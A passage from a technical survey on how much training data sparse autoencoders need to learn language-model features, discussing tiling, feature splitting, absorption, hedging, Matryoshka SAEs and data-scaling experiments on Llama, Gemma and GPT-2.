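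More data would not change this split, and the frequency threshold in the Claude survey does not show whether it happens in practice. In the model, the frequency of the rarest feature with a latent falls as m^(−(1+α)) or m^(−(1+β)), whichever is slower. With β = 0.05, this is almost the same as the 1/m pattern that Templeton and colleagues observed. Tiling could therefore be using most of Claude's latents while the threshold still falls roughly as 1/m.

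### Evidence of tiling in real models

Which case applies to real models is unresolved. The speculative estimate from language-model scaling puts α between 0.07 and 0.34. Michaud and colleagues measured a β of about 0.05 on the surfaces of artificial spheres with six to eight dimensions, and the gains on the higher-dimensional spheres continued to at least 10,000 latents. These values of α and β would mean severe tiling.

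The result reversed when the points varied in strength as well as position, and the SAEs stopped benefiting from extra latents after about two per dimension. In Anthropic's July 2024 updates, Chris Olah gave a theoretical reason to expect this variation. If a representation is linear, he argued, a feature's intensity should correspond to scaling, so each point on a manifold extends into a ray from the origin. Michaud and colleagues consider this the best argument against severe tiling. It may not be decisive, because a model might also bend a manifold through extra dimensions to keep neighbouring values apart, and they are unsure how an SAE would handle that.

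They also checked whether latents crowd together in real dictionaries, since latents packed along a small manifold should point in almost the same direction. In Gemma Scope SAEs, very few latents had such a close neighbour. Some dictionaries had 10 to 100 latents with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour, but in the one dictionary they checked, those neighbours were all dead. Dictionaries for the image model Inception-v1 had many more close pairs, but these might be duplicates.

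In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) tested known manifolds in Llama-3.1-8B, including years, colours, temperatures and days of the week. They trained five types of SAE on 500 million tokens, with dictionaries 8 and 16 times as large as d, and analysed only the SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance. For each manifold, they added latents one at a time, each time choosing the one that explained the most of what remained. Reconstruction kept improving well past the number of dimensions the manifold occupies, whereas an efficient dictionary would have needed only a small fixed group of latents.

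Individual latents responded to limited regions of a manifold, and several often covered the same region. On the manifold for years, many SAEs had some latents that fired on years with a particular last digit and others that carried information about the decade. Bhalla and colleagues call this mixture of tiling and redundancy "dilution". They also note that latents on the same manifold need not point in similar directions, which makes the earlier search for crowding less conclusive.

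This is good evidence that real SAEs use more latents on manifolds than they need. The study did not measure the number of latents per manifold over a wide range of dictionary sizes, so it does not establish that the excess grows without limit. If the number levels off at a few dozen per manifold, the excess takes up a modest share of a dictionary with millions of latents. In the study's artificial data, representations were most compact when k was close to the number of manifolds active at once, and a higher k produced more redundancy.

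### Two explanations for the remaining error

The part of the activations that SAEs miss affects what the model does. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with the output of their 16-million-latent SAE, GPT-4's prediction loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% as much compute.

Olah suggested in July 2024 that most of a model's features may be too rare for dictionary learning to detect, and compared them to dark matter in astronomy. These might include features for memorised passages as well as for obscure people and places. He wrote that it may be effectively impossible to find features below some frequency without a far more efficient method.

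Whether such features explain much of the error depends on how quickly frequency falls with rank. Suppose all features are equally strong and a dictionary covers the 12 million most common of 1.2 billion. If frequency is proportional to 1/rank, the missing 99% of features account for about a fifth of the total variation. If it is proportional to rank^(−1.2), they account for only about 2%. A dictionary could therefore miss an enormous number of features that contribute little to the error, which is consistent with Olah's remark that they are individually less important.

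In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tested how well a linear map could predict an SAE's error (the activation minus its reconstruction) from the original activation. They used about 247,000 activations from the language models Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. The map typically explained about half of the variation in the error, ranging from 15% to 72% across SAEs. A separate linear probe predicted 70% to 95% of the variation in the error's squared length.

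This predictability is compatible with missing features. A feature that the SAE has not learned, and that is nearly perpendicular to those it has, passes from the activation into the error unchanged, and a linear map can copy it. Engels and colleagues accordingly split the error into three parts:

error = missing features + dense structure + distortion

Some researchers argue that the predictable half of the SAE's error consists mostly of missing features and dense structure, and the unpredictable half mostly of distortion. Dense structure is anything in the activation that is not a sparse sum of directions, such as noise or a representation spread over many dimensions. Distortion comes from the SAE's mistakes in reconstructing the features it has learned.

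In the middle layers studied, the predictable part of the error shrank as dictionaries grew, while the unpredictable part stayed about constant at a fixed L0. In some other layers, the unpredictable part also declined a little. Larger SAEs mostly did poorly on the same tokens as smaller ones, which fits a constant source of error better than a series of newly learned rare features.

A new SAE trained on the unpredictable part of the error from one dictionary with 16,000 latents left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for one trained on the predictable part. Its latents were also about 5 percentage points less interpretable. These differences are in the expected direction but small. The method for separating the two parts worked in a simulation built from real SAE latents, where estimated distortion had a correlation of 0.90 with the distortion added. It failed in a simulation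 with random directions, so its accuracy depends on real features being arranged like SAE latents.

If rare features cause most of the reconstruction error, training a larger dictionary on proportionally more text should keep reducing the error, and the new latents should be about as interpretable as the old ones. Adding text without adding latents would help much less, because the rare features would still have no latents. If the error comes mainly from dense structure or distortion, it should level off even when latents and text grow together.

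The constant terms in the two scaling laws suggest that the error has a floor. But with a long tail of features whose frequencies fall almost exactly as 1/rank, the error would shrink so slowly that it might look like a floor in current experiments. The results from Engels and colleagues suggest a mixture of the two. For the 16,000-latent dictionary, the predictable and unpredictable parts of the error were about equal, so more latents and data could remove at most about half of it.

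Reducing the remaining error probably requires a different kind of SAE. A slower, more accurate encoder cut the total error by only 3% to 5% and left the unpredictable part almost unchanged. The outputs of SAEs on earlier parts of the model predicted 4% to 14% of that part. Dense structure may be easier to handle. Engels and colleagues suggest adding a small linear channel alongside the sparse latents, and their linear maps needed only 150,000 activations to fit.

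## Feature splitting and what it does to the data requirement

The smallest of the three Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries has one latent for San Francisco. Templeton and colleagues found two in the dictionary of 4 million latents and eleven in the dictionary of 34 million. These latents point in similar directions, but each responds to something more specific, which is called feature splitting. Near them, the two larger dictionaries also have a group of latents for earthquakes. The smallest dictionary has no counterpart for this group, and even its nearest latents seem unrelated.

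Both kinds of latent need training data, but only the earthquake latents add a new concept to the dictionary. Two other effects change what existing latents respond to. In feature absorption, a general latent stops activating on cases that a more specific latent covers. In hedging, the dictionary has too few latents to represent two correlated features separately, so the latent for one also represents part of the other.

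| Effect | What happens | As the dictionary grows |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | A concept without a latent gets one | Reaches rarer concepts |
| Splitting | Several specific latents replace a general one | More common |
| Absorption | A general latent stays silent where a specific one fires | Worse |
| Hedging | A latent mixes in part of a correlated feature | Better |

### The data cost of a split

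Suppose a latent has frequency p and splits into eleven equally common parts that never fire together. Each part has frequency p/11, so it takes eleven times as much text to occur as many times as the original did. If the original fires on one token in 100,000, the 7,900 occurrences from the averaging calculation take 790 million tokens. After the split, the same number of occurrences of each part takes 8.7 billion.

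The parts are unlikely to be equally common. If their frequencies follow Zipf's law, the rarest part accounts for one in 33 of the original feature's occurrences and needs 26 billion tokens. Parts that often fire together would need fewer tokens, because their frequencies add up to more than p.

Telling similar directions apart also requires more precise estimates of them. Two unit vectors with a cosine of 0.5 are a distance of 1 apart, but with a cosine of 0.9 the distance is 0.45. If the acceptable error is a fixed fraction of that distance, the second pair needs five times as many occurrences. Reconstruction requires less precision, since confusing two latents that point in almost the same direction adds little error.

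The San Francisco latents made up a fairly steady share of the dictionary, with 0.97 per million alive latents in the smallest, 0.74 in the middle one and 0.92 in the largest. If other topics behave the same way, splitting does not change the rule that data must grow in proportion to the number of alive latents. However, much of the extra data goes into adding detail to topics that smaller dictionaries already cover.

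### How many latents are new

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues developed a method called stitching to measure how much of a larger dictionary is new. They trained eight SAEs, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents, on one layer of GPT-2 small, using 300 million tokens for each. For every latent in a larger SAE, they found the most similar direction in a smaller one. If the cosine similarity was below 0.7, they classed the latent as novel. Otherwise they classed it as a reconstruction latent, which represents much the same information as the smaller SAE.

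Compared with a 768-latent SAE, a 1,536-latent SAE had 657 novel latents and 879 reconstruction latents. One of the novel latents fires on the phrase "make sure". Its closest match in the smaller SAE, with a cosine similarity of only 0.35, fires on words like "suggest" and "note". Bussmann and Leask tested the classification in an earlier post on the same experiments, *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, by adding the larger SAE's latents to the smaller SAE one at a time. Reconstruction improved for 628 of the 657 novel latents. It got worse for 598 of the 879 reconstruction latents, because the SAE then represented the same information twice.

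By this count, 43% of the larger dictionary was new, while the post's summary gives about 35%. Both figures understate the share of added latents that were new, because a dictionary twice as large also has to represent what the smaller one did. If each of the 768 old latents kept one close counterpart, 657 of the 768 added latents (86%) were new and only 111 refined old ones. With the 35% figure, 70% of the added latents were new.

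The cutoff of 0.7 is somewhat arbitrary. A latent that combines an old direction with an equally strong, orthogonal new one has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the old direction, so it would count as novel if the new component were slightly stronger. For two Gemma Scope SAEs, the best threshold was 0.4. When Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of the same size, 6% of latents had no close match, so a small part of the novelty is unrelated to size. A dictionary of 768 latents leaves a great deal to discover, so the share of new latents may be lower when a dictionary grows from 12 million to 24 million.

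Swapping the old latents for their counterparts in the larger SAE almost always reduced the number active per token, though most swaps slightly increased the reconstruction error. The refinements therefore mainly made the code sparser. Bussmann and Leask also built a dictionary from only the novel latents in SAEs of increasing size. It had about 40,000 latents and, after they retrained the decoder on 100 million tokens, reconstructed better than the ordinary SAE with 98,304. However, these combined dictionaries activate many more latents per token (110 against 44 in one comparison of similar sizes), which by itself improves reconstruction.

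### Latents made of other latents

A larger dictionary can also combine features. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes independently. Six latents can describe every coloured shape, with two active at a time. Nine latents, one for each combination, can do it with only one active, which lowers the sparsity penalty.

Learning a latent for each combination of features takes more data than learning a latent for each feature. Suppose there are 100 equally common colours and 100 equally common shapes. A dictionary with one latent per colour and one per shape would need 200 latents, each active on 1% of coloured shapes. A dictionary with one latent per combination would need 10,000, each active on 0.01%, so it would take a hundred times as much text to see each latent active as often.

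Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations in GPT-2 small by training a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of one of their dictionaries. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents, called meta-latents, with about four active per direction. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, GPT-4o-mini picked the correct latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size.

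From these experiments, Leask and colleagues argue that SAEs do not find canonical units, meaning a unique and complete set of features that cannot be broken down further. Small dictionaries are incomplete because larger ones contain novel latents, and some latents in large dictionaries break down into simpler ones. They recommend choosing a dictionary size to suit the task. On this view, no dictionary size is final, so there is no single answer to how much data is enough.

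The evidence for incompleteness is stronger than the evidence for combination. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, and some of the unexplained variance could be specific to Einstein. A model might also have a separate Einstein feature that shares components with its features for Germany and physics. The study covered two small models and no dictionary near the size of Anthropic's. Leask and colleagues remain unsure whether canonical units exist.

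### How absorption was measured

Splitting a latent for the letter L into one for capitals and one for lower case does little harm, because a researcher can find both and use them together. Absorption is harder to notice. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied it in *A is for Absorption* using first-letter identification, a task with known answers.

One Gemma Scope SAE has a latent that appears to mean "starts with S". It fires on most such words but not on "short", where a latent for the word "short" fires instead. The "short" latent's decoder direction has a cosine of 0.12 with the direction a linear probe uses to detect an initial S, about a fifth of the cosine for the "starts with S" latent. But the "short" latent fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes roughly the same amount along the probe's direction. Removing the "short" latent strongly reduced the model's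 tendency to name the correct letter, but removing only the part of it that excludes the probe's direction had no significant effect.

To count such cases, they trained a probe for each letter on the model's activations and found the latent or latents that best identify that letter. They then looked for words that the probe classified correctly but on which none of these latents fired. For each of these words, they estimated how much every active latent contributed to naming the letter. They counted the word as an absorption if one latent contributed far more than any other and pointed at least slightly in the probe's direction. The absorption rate is the number of absorptions divided by the number of words the probe classified correctly.

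Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active latents per token. Their measure probably underestimates absorption, because it misses cases where several latents share the absorbed feature or where the main latent still fires weakly.

### Why more data does not prevent absorption

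Let s and h be orthogonal unit vectors for the features "starts with S" and "short", so that the activation on "short" is s + h. An SAE with one latent for each feature uses the code (1, 1), which has a sparsity penalty of 2λ. If the first latent's encoder instead subtracts h, that latent is 1 − 1 = 0 on "short". If the second latent's decoder column also becomes s + h, the code (0, 1) reconstructs the activation perfectly with a penalty of only λ, and nothing changes for other words that start with S.

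Intermediate solutions help too. If the second latent absorbs a share δ of the S direction, the reconstruction is still perfect and the penalty on "short" is (2 − δ)λ. The average loss therefore falls by

λpδ

where p is the frequency of "short". As with the gain from giving a rare feature its own latent, more data does not change this saving.

As *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* points out, the proof compares only one family of solutions, without biases and with decoder columns of any length, so it does not show that the best possible SAE absorbs. Fixing the column lengths doesn't remove the incentive to absorb. The column s + h has length √2, so the penalty with full absorption is 1.41λ, still less than the 2λ without absorption. A TopK SAE has no such penalty, but absorption frees one of its k places for another latent.

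Chanin and colleagues also produced absorption in a simulation where data was plentiful. They trained an SAE with four latents on 100 million artificial activations containing four features. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all of them. When one specific feature could occur only together with a more general one, the SAE absorbed the general feature into the specific feature's latent, despite seeing about 5 million examples of the two together. When the specific feature came with the general one only 95% of the time, the general feature's latent still fired when both were present, but at about two-thirds of its usual strength.

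*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives a more general condition for when training can settle on the true features. Roughly, when any one feature is off, the others must still be able to take their full range of values. Independent features meet this condition, but a general feature and its special case do not, because the special case cannot occur without the general one.

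Absorption matters for coverage because a concept's dedicated latent can miss some cases of that concept. A latent for deception might not activate on a particular type of deception that has its own latent. To catch every case, a researcher would also have to find the specific latents, each of which is rarer than the general concept and needs more text to learn.

### Hedging in dictionaries that are too small

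A smaller dictionary reduces absorption but increases hedging. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) traced hedging to the reconstruction error rather than the sparsity penalty. In the paper's simplest example, an SAE has a single latent for two features. The first feature is active on 25% of samples. The second is active on a fifth of those samples and no others. The latent learned a mixture containing about a quarter as much of the second feature as of the first, when ideally it would represent only the first.

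This follows from a short calculation. If the latent points exactly along the first feature, it fails to reconstruct the second on 5% of samples, for an average squared error of 0.05. Tilting it 13 degrees towards the second feature adds a small error when the first is alone but reduces the error by more when both are present. The average squared error falls to 0.038, the minimum for a single latent without biases. At that angle, the second feature's share is 0.24 times the first's, in line with the experiment. More samples would only bring the latent closer to this wrong direction.

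If two features are negatively correlated, the latent for one includes a negative component of the other. In a language model, almost every feature is somewhat correlated with features that lack latents, so most latents probably contain small components of many other features.

To measure hedging in real models, the researchers trained SAEs on 250 million tokens, then trained two copies of each on the same further 250 million, one with 64 added latents and one without. If the old latents had been hedging, they should lose the parts that the new latents represent. In one example, a new latent for style sheets in web pages took over part of an existing latent for the HTML attribute that links to them. Hedging was far more severe in Gemma-2-2B dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer, but was still present at 65,536, the largest size tested. So a latent for a common concept can remain slightly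 wrong, however many examples it is trained on, until the related concepts have latents too.

### The wrong number of active latents

Limiting how many latents can be active has a similar effect, even when the dictionary has room for every feature. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built artificial data with 50 correlated features, of which 11 were active on average, and trained SAEs with 50 latents on 15 million samples. Even the rarest feature occurred about 750,000 times. With L0 set to 11, the SAE recovered the features exactly. With L0 set to 5, it mixed correlated features, which affected every latent. With L0 set to 18, it also learned some mixtures, but many latents were correct.

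The SAE trained at an L0 of 5 had a squared error of 2.73, while the true dictionary restricted to the same L0 had an error of 4.88. When few latents can be active, a latent that also includes some of the features that usually occur with its own makes up for those left out. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso proved that in this situation the true dictionary isn't even a local minimum of the loss, so training moves away from it wherever it starts. An SAE whose L0 started at 2 and gradually moved to 11 still had many wrong latents at the end, while one that started at 20 recovered the features.

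Nobody knows the right L0 for a language model, but one proposed guide is how much the decoder directions overlap, since latents become more alike when they mix features. In tests on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B with 32,768 latents, overlap rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. SAEs near that value also did best at identifying known concepts from a few latents. The method is better at ruling out values that are much too low than at finding the best one, because overlap sometimes stays flat over a wide range. Many public SAEs use an L0 below 100.

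If about 200 features are active per token, the earlier data estimates for k = 80 are too low. With features of equal strength, the number of occurrences needed for an error of 0.1 rises from 7,900 to 19,900. This increase depends on how many features the language model activates, so choosing a smaller L0 for the SAE does not avoid it.

### Matryoshka SAEs

The main attempt to keep general latents in large dictionaries changes the training loss. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, put the latents in a fixed order and trained several nested dictionaries together. Their largest version used the first 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and finally all 65,536 latents. Each nested dictionary must reconstruct the activation alone, and the loss adds up their errors:

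loss = ‖x − x̂₂₀₄₈‖² + ‖x − x̂₆₁₄₄‖² + … + ‖x − x̂₆₅₅₃₆‖²

where each subscript is the number of latents used. If "starts with S" is among the first 2,048 latents and "short" is not, the smallest dictionary needs the general latent to fire on "short". Going silent there would now increase the loss.

They compared this design with BatchTopK SAEs trained on the same 500 million tokens from Gemma-2-2B, at an L0 of 40.

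| Measure | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents per first letter | 1 | 3 |
| Explained variance | 70% | 72% |

Bussmann and colleagues report that training Matryoshka SAEs with five nested dictionaries took about 50% longer. The two-point loss in explained variance is similar to what one doubling of the dictionary gained in the Llama-3.1-8B scaling experiments. As dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, Matryoshka SAEs held steady or improved on almost all the measures tested, while other designs often got worse.

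*Feature Hedging* showed that the small inner dictionaries reintroduce hedging. Hedging adds the specific feature to the general latent's encoder, while absorption subtracts it, so the two errors can partly cancel. Giving each nested dictionary 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one improved several scores over both the ordinary Matryoshka SAE and the BatchTopK SAE, but no single weight can cancel the errors for every feature.

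Other remedies include the SAE that *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) builds around matching pursuit and the training term that *C²R* (2026) adds to encourage consistency across samples.

The nested design may help rare concepts less than common ones. A general latent is protected from a more specific one only if at least one nested dictionary contains the general latent but not the specific one. The inner dictionaries favour features that are useful on many tokens, so a rare general concept will probably end up among the last 34,816 latents together with its own special cases. Nothing in the loss then stops the special cases from absorbing the general concept.

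### Whether splitting is finer resolution or an artefact

The argument for finer resolution is that many of the specific latents describe real distinctions. Capital and lower-case L are different tokens, and it is useful for a model to treat them differently. In the stitching experiments, Bussmann and Leask found that a weekday latent in the smallest GPT-2 dictionary split into latents for individual days in a dictionary with 49,152 latents. The weekday latent's direction was close to the average of the individual days' directions, so the small dictionary had evidently learned a coarse version of the same structure. If a larger dictionary separates things that the model separates, the added detail justifies the additional data.

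The Matryoshka comparison is the best evidence that splitting is an artefact. With the same model, data and dictionary size, changing the loss reduced the number of latents per letter from three to one, so the other two were not needed to represent the letter. Extra latents can also lower the loss when there are no more features to find. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a distribution on which a random dictionary of 1,000 latents has a lower loss than the best dictionary of two.

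The two positions are compatible, because specific latents can be real while the loss of the general one is an artefact. The experiment on "short" supports this for first letters, since the model still used the general "starts with S" direction on a word where the general latent was silent. No comparable test exists for San Francisco. Templeton and colleagues identified the eleven latents by their directions and what they respond to, which does not show whether Claude also uses a single San Francisco direction.

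The data requirement depends on the level of detail a researcher needs. If training preserves the general latent, that latent keeps its frequency p and needs no more occurrences than it did in a small dictionary. A latent for one of eleven equally common subtopics needs at least eleven times as much text, or a training set in which that subtopic is more common.

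## How many activations reconstruction needs

Good reconstruction needs less data than the other goals because common features account for most of the variation in activations. The most direct measurements come from *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, in which Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov varied the number of unique activations while keeping the length of training fixed. In many other comparisons, an SAE trained on less data also gets fewer updates.

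### Fewer unique activations, same length of training

Koriagin and colleagues trained 96 BatchTopK SAEs, with an average of 32 active latents, on layer 15 activations from Llama-3.1-8B running on web text. They combined four dictionary sizes, from about 16,000 to 131,000 latents, with three training lengths of 128 million, 640 million and 1.28 billion activation presentations. For each combination they trained eight SAEs. One received a new activation at every presentation, and the other seven received smaller stored sets repeated 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 times.

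Repeating activations is a poor substitute for using new ones when the stored set is very small. With 128 million presentations, a 16,000-latent dictionary explained 58.0% of the variance when trained on one million activations repeated 128 times, and 63.9% when every activation was new. For a 65,000-latent dictionary, the figures were 58.6% and 66.5%. With only one million activations, the 65,000-latent dictionary did no better than a dictionary half its size, so the extra latents didn't help without more varied data.

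As the stored set grows, explained variance rises quickly and then levels off. Koriagin and colleagues took the plateau to start at the smallest set that came within 0.5 percentage points of the best SAE in the same series. These are the results for 1.28 billion presentations:

| Latents | Best explained variance | Unique activations at the plateau | Passes over the stored set |
|---|---|---|---|
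| 16,384 | 65.3% | 20 million | 64 |
| 32,768 | 68.1% | 40 million | 32 |
| 65,536 | 70.3% | 80 million | 16 |
| 131,072 | 72.0% | 160 million | 8 |

Dividing 20 million by 16,384 gives about 1,220 unique activations per latent. The ratio is the same in every row because the number of unique activations doubles whenever the dictionary size doubles.

This constant is approximate. Each stored set was twice the size of the next smaller one, so the plateau could begin anywhere between 610 and 1,220 activations per latent. The constant also depends on the tolerance. At 640 million presentations, tightening the tolerance from 0.5 to 0.25 points doubled the required set for three of the four dictionaries. Half a point is not negligible, since the last doubling of the dictionary gained only 1.7 points. Each setting was run only once, so some of these small differences may be due to chance.

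The figure for the largest dictionary is the least certain. The three smaller dictionaries needed the same number of stored activations whether training used 640 million or 1.28 billion presentations. The largest reached its plateau at 80 million activations in the shorter runs, but its best score there was only 71.1%, which suggests it needed more training. Without runs longer than 1.28 billion presentations, it is unclear whether 160 million activations would still be enough with further training.

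The general pattern held in other settings, all tested with about 32,000 latents. Explained variance also levelled off in an early and a late layer of Llama and in three Qwen3 models. TopK and JumpReLU SAEs needed the same 40 million activations as BatchTopK. SAEs also needed 40 million activations on Python code, but 80 million on mathematical text.

An earlier experiment on GPT-2 small is roughly consistent with these numbers. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with 46,080 latents on different amounts of text. About 51 million tokens were clearly too few for a standard SAE, but the results for 205 million, 410 million and 819 million hardly differed. The rule of 1,220 unique activations per latent would require 56 million, each shown many times. The shortest run had nearly that many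 but showed each only once, so too little training may have hurt it more than too little variety.

In practice, repeating activations mainly saves storage. At two bytes per number, 160 million Llama activations take up 1.3 terabytes, compared with 10.5 terabytes for 1.28 billion. The saving in compute depends on the size of the dictionary. Producing one activation from the middle of an 8-billion-parameter model takes roughly 8 billion operations, and training a 131,000-latent SAE on it takes about 6.4 billion. Eight passes over a stored set therefore take about half as much compute as one pass over eight times as many fresh activations. With a million latents, training the SAE takes most of the compute, and the saving falls to about 12%.

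### A formula for repeated data

Koriagin and colleagues estimated how much a repeated activation helps training, using a formula from *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023). For that paper, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained more than 400 language models on repeated text. Repeating text a few times worked almost as well as using new text. For example, a model with 8.7 billion parameters that went through 44 billion tokens four times ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one trained on 178 billion different tokens. After about 16 passes, more repetition helped very little.

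Their formula assumes that the value of a repeat falls exponentially, so that the r-th repeat is worth e^(−r/R\*) as much as a fresh sample. Integrating this over R repeats of U unique activations gives the effective number of activations, N:

N = U × [1 + R\*(1 − e^(−R/R\*))]

R counts the passes after the first, so eight passes give R = 7. When R is much smaller than R\*, repeated data is worth almost as much as new data. N cannot exceed U(1 + R\*), however many repeats there are.

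The best fit to the 96 runs gives R\* for SAEs and fills in the constants of the earlier formula for explained variance:

R\* = 103.3 · m^(−0.526)

explained variance = 0.760 − 0.328 · m^(−0.486) − 0.440 · N^(−0.477)

The second term is the loss from having too few latents, and the third is the loss from having too little data. In this formula, m appears to be in thousands of latents and N in millions of activations. With those units, the formula gives 0.760 − 0.043 − 0.015 = 0.702 for 64,000 latents and 1.28 billion fresh activations, and the best observed score was 0.703. If m and N were plain counts, it would give 0.758, far above any score in the 96 runs.

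As a worked example, take the largest dictionary, with 160 million activations shown eight times. For m = 128, R\* is 8.05, so

N = 160 × [1 + 8.05 × (1 − e^(−7/8.05))] ≈ 160 × 5.68 ≈ 908 million

Eight passes over the stored set count as about 71% as much data as 1.28 billion fresh activations. But predicted explained variance only falls from 0.714 with fresh data to 0.712, because the data term shrinks slowly as data is added.

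Repeats lose their value sooner in larger dictionaries. R\* falls from 24 at 16,000 latents to 8 at 128,000. A single R\* for all dictionaries fits clearly worse than separate values. Its best value is 13.7, close to the 15 or so that Muennighoff and colleagues found for language models.

The formula's typical error is 0.48 percentage points, almost as large as the tolerance that defines the plateau, so it predicts scores better than it locates the plateau. When fitted to only the shortest and longest runs, it predicted the scores at 640 million presentations with a typical error of 0.31 points. But the plateau it predicted matched the observed one in only six of the twelve combinations of dictionary size and training length, and was one step too large in the other six.

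Koriagin and colleagues conclude that the stored set need not grow with the length of training. Their measurements support this for a doubling from 640 million to 1.28 billion presentations, but their formula implies that it fails for much longer runs. For the largest dictionary, the formula puts the start of the plateau, where repeated data do about as well as fresh data in a run of the same length, at 93 million unique activations for 1.28 billion presentations and about 320 million for ten times as many. Training that dictionary on 12.8 billion fresh activations instead of 1.28 billion would still raise its explained variance by about one point, according to the formula. Repeating the same 160 million activations forever would add only about 0.3 points to the result after eight passes.

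### Extrapolating to millions of latents

If 1,220 unique activations per latent were enough for a dictionary of any size, Anthropic's smallest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, with about 1 million latents, would need about 1.3 billion activations. The largest, with 34 million latents, would need about 41 billion, which would take up about 340 terabytes at Llama's activation size.

Both figures lie well outside the tested range, since the smaller dictionary is 8 times the size of the largest that Koriagin and colleagues trained, and the larger is about 260 times the size. The experiment located each plateau only to within a factor of two, so the number of activations needed could have grown by 4 to 16 times as the dictionary grew eightfold. If those rates continued up to 34 million latents, reconstruction would need between about 3 billion and 260 billion unique activations.

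Some evidence suggests slower growth. The fitted formula puts the start of the plateau at 35 million activations for the smallest tested dictionary and 93 million for the largest, only 2.7 times as many. The convergence trend for GPT-4, m^0.65, also grows more slowly than m, though it describes training length rather than the number of unique activations. Counting only the 12 million alive latents in the largest Claude dictionary would also lower the requirement, to 15 billion activations.

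However, the rule assumes that the SAE trains on the stored activations many times. The largest dictionary in the experiment had about 9,800 presentations per latent, and the same ratio for 34 million latents would require about 330 billion presentations. The GPT-4 dictionary had only about 2,500 per latent. Repetition may also help little at this scale. Extrapolating the formula to 34 million latents gives an R\* of about 0.4, which means that all repeats together would add less than half as much as one pass over fresh activations.

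### Benchmark scores at different data budgets

Besides good reconstruction, researchers want latents that identify concepts and allow precise changes to the model's behaviour. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues tested how these abilities depend on the amount of training data. They trained four types of SAE on 5, 25, 50 and 500 million activations from three language models and evaluated them with SAEBench, a standard set of tests. The scores below are for a BatchTopK SAE with 16,384 latents, 80 of them active on average, trained on randomly sampled activations from Gemma-2-2B. Higher is better in every row.

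| Test | Meaning of a high score | 5M | 25M | 50M | 500M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | The model still predicts text well when it uses the SAE's output | 0.979 | 0.985 | 0.985 | 0.987 |
| One minus absorption | General latents fire where they should | 0.947 | 0.928 | 0.950 | 0.907 |
| Sparse probing | A single latent can identify a concept | 0.732 | 0.787 | 0.729 | 0.765 |
| Automated interpretability | A written description of a latent predicts when it fires | 0.815 | 0.833 | 0.835 | 0.821 |
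| Spurious correlation removal | Removing a few latents stops a classifier from using a misleading cue | 0.352 | 0.366 | 0.356 | 0.354 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Removing the latents for one class leaves other classes alone | 0.047 | 0.043 | 0.050 | 0.039 |
| RAVEL | Changing one attribute leaves other attributes alone | 0.555 | 0.540 | 0.578 | 0.573 |
| Unlearning | Suppressing latents removes one area of knowledge but not others | 0.041 | 0.101 | 0.024 | 0.065 |

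Loss recovered is the only metric that improves consistently with more data, and it already reaches 97.9% with 5 million activations. The remaining improvement, to 98.7%, looks small because 0% is set by replacing all of the layer's activations with zeros. The share of loss not recovered falls from 2.1% to 1.3%, so the SAE trained on 5 million activations increases the model's loss by about 60% more than the SAE that reaches 98.7%.

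Each column describes a single SAE, so many of the differences between budgets may be chance. Ghosh and colleagues also compared budgets across matched pairs of Gemma SAEs with different sizes and sparsity settings, which gives firmer results. Automated interpretability was 2.0 points higher with 500 million activations than with 5 million for ReLU SAEs, and 3.2 points higher for BatchTopK. The advantage of 500 million over 50 million was much smaller. Sparse probing improved by 1.8 points for ReLU SAEs but fell by 2.2 points for BatchTopK, a drop that could easily be chance. The tests of targeted changes mostly showed no clear benefit from more data.

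Absorption became worse with more data. In the ReLU SAEs, the average absorption rate was 9.8 percentage points higher with 500 million activations than with 5 million, and 3.0 points higher than with 50 million. In one ReLU SAE with 65,536 latents, about 100 of them active, the rate rose from 41% to 52%. The BatchTopK averages also rose, but the differences were not statistically significant.

This fits the earlier explanation that absorption lowers the training loss. An SAE trained on little data may not yet have learned the specific latents that would fire in place of the general ones in some cases. Koriagin and colleagues also found that absorption rose with the number of unique activations in their dictionaries of 32,000 and 64,000 latents. They kept the number of presentations fixed, so longer training cannot be the whole cause. Their probing scores barely changed with the number of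 unique activations. In the same two dictionaries, automated interpretability came close to its best value only at 160 million unique activations, two to four times as many as explained variance needed, though the differences were small.

It is unclear how far the results from Ghosh and colleagues isolate the effect of data. They write that each activation was used once and that every budget had the same number of optimisation steps, but these cannot both be true with the fixed batch size they report. If each activation was used once, the 5-million run had about 2,400 updates and the 500-million run about 244,000. The good scores at 5 million would then be more impressive, but the gains at larger budgets could have come from more varied data or from longer training.

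Despite the similar scores, few latents at the smaller budgets closely matched those of the 500-million run. Choosing activations for diversity instead of at random improved scores on some tests and lowered them on others.

### Why rare features barely affect explained variance

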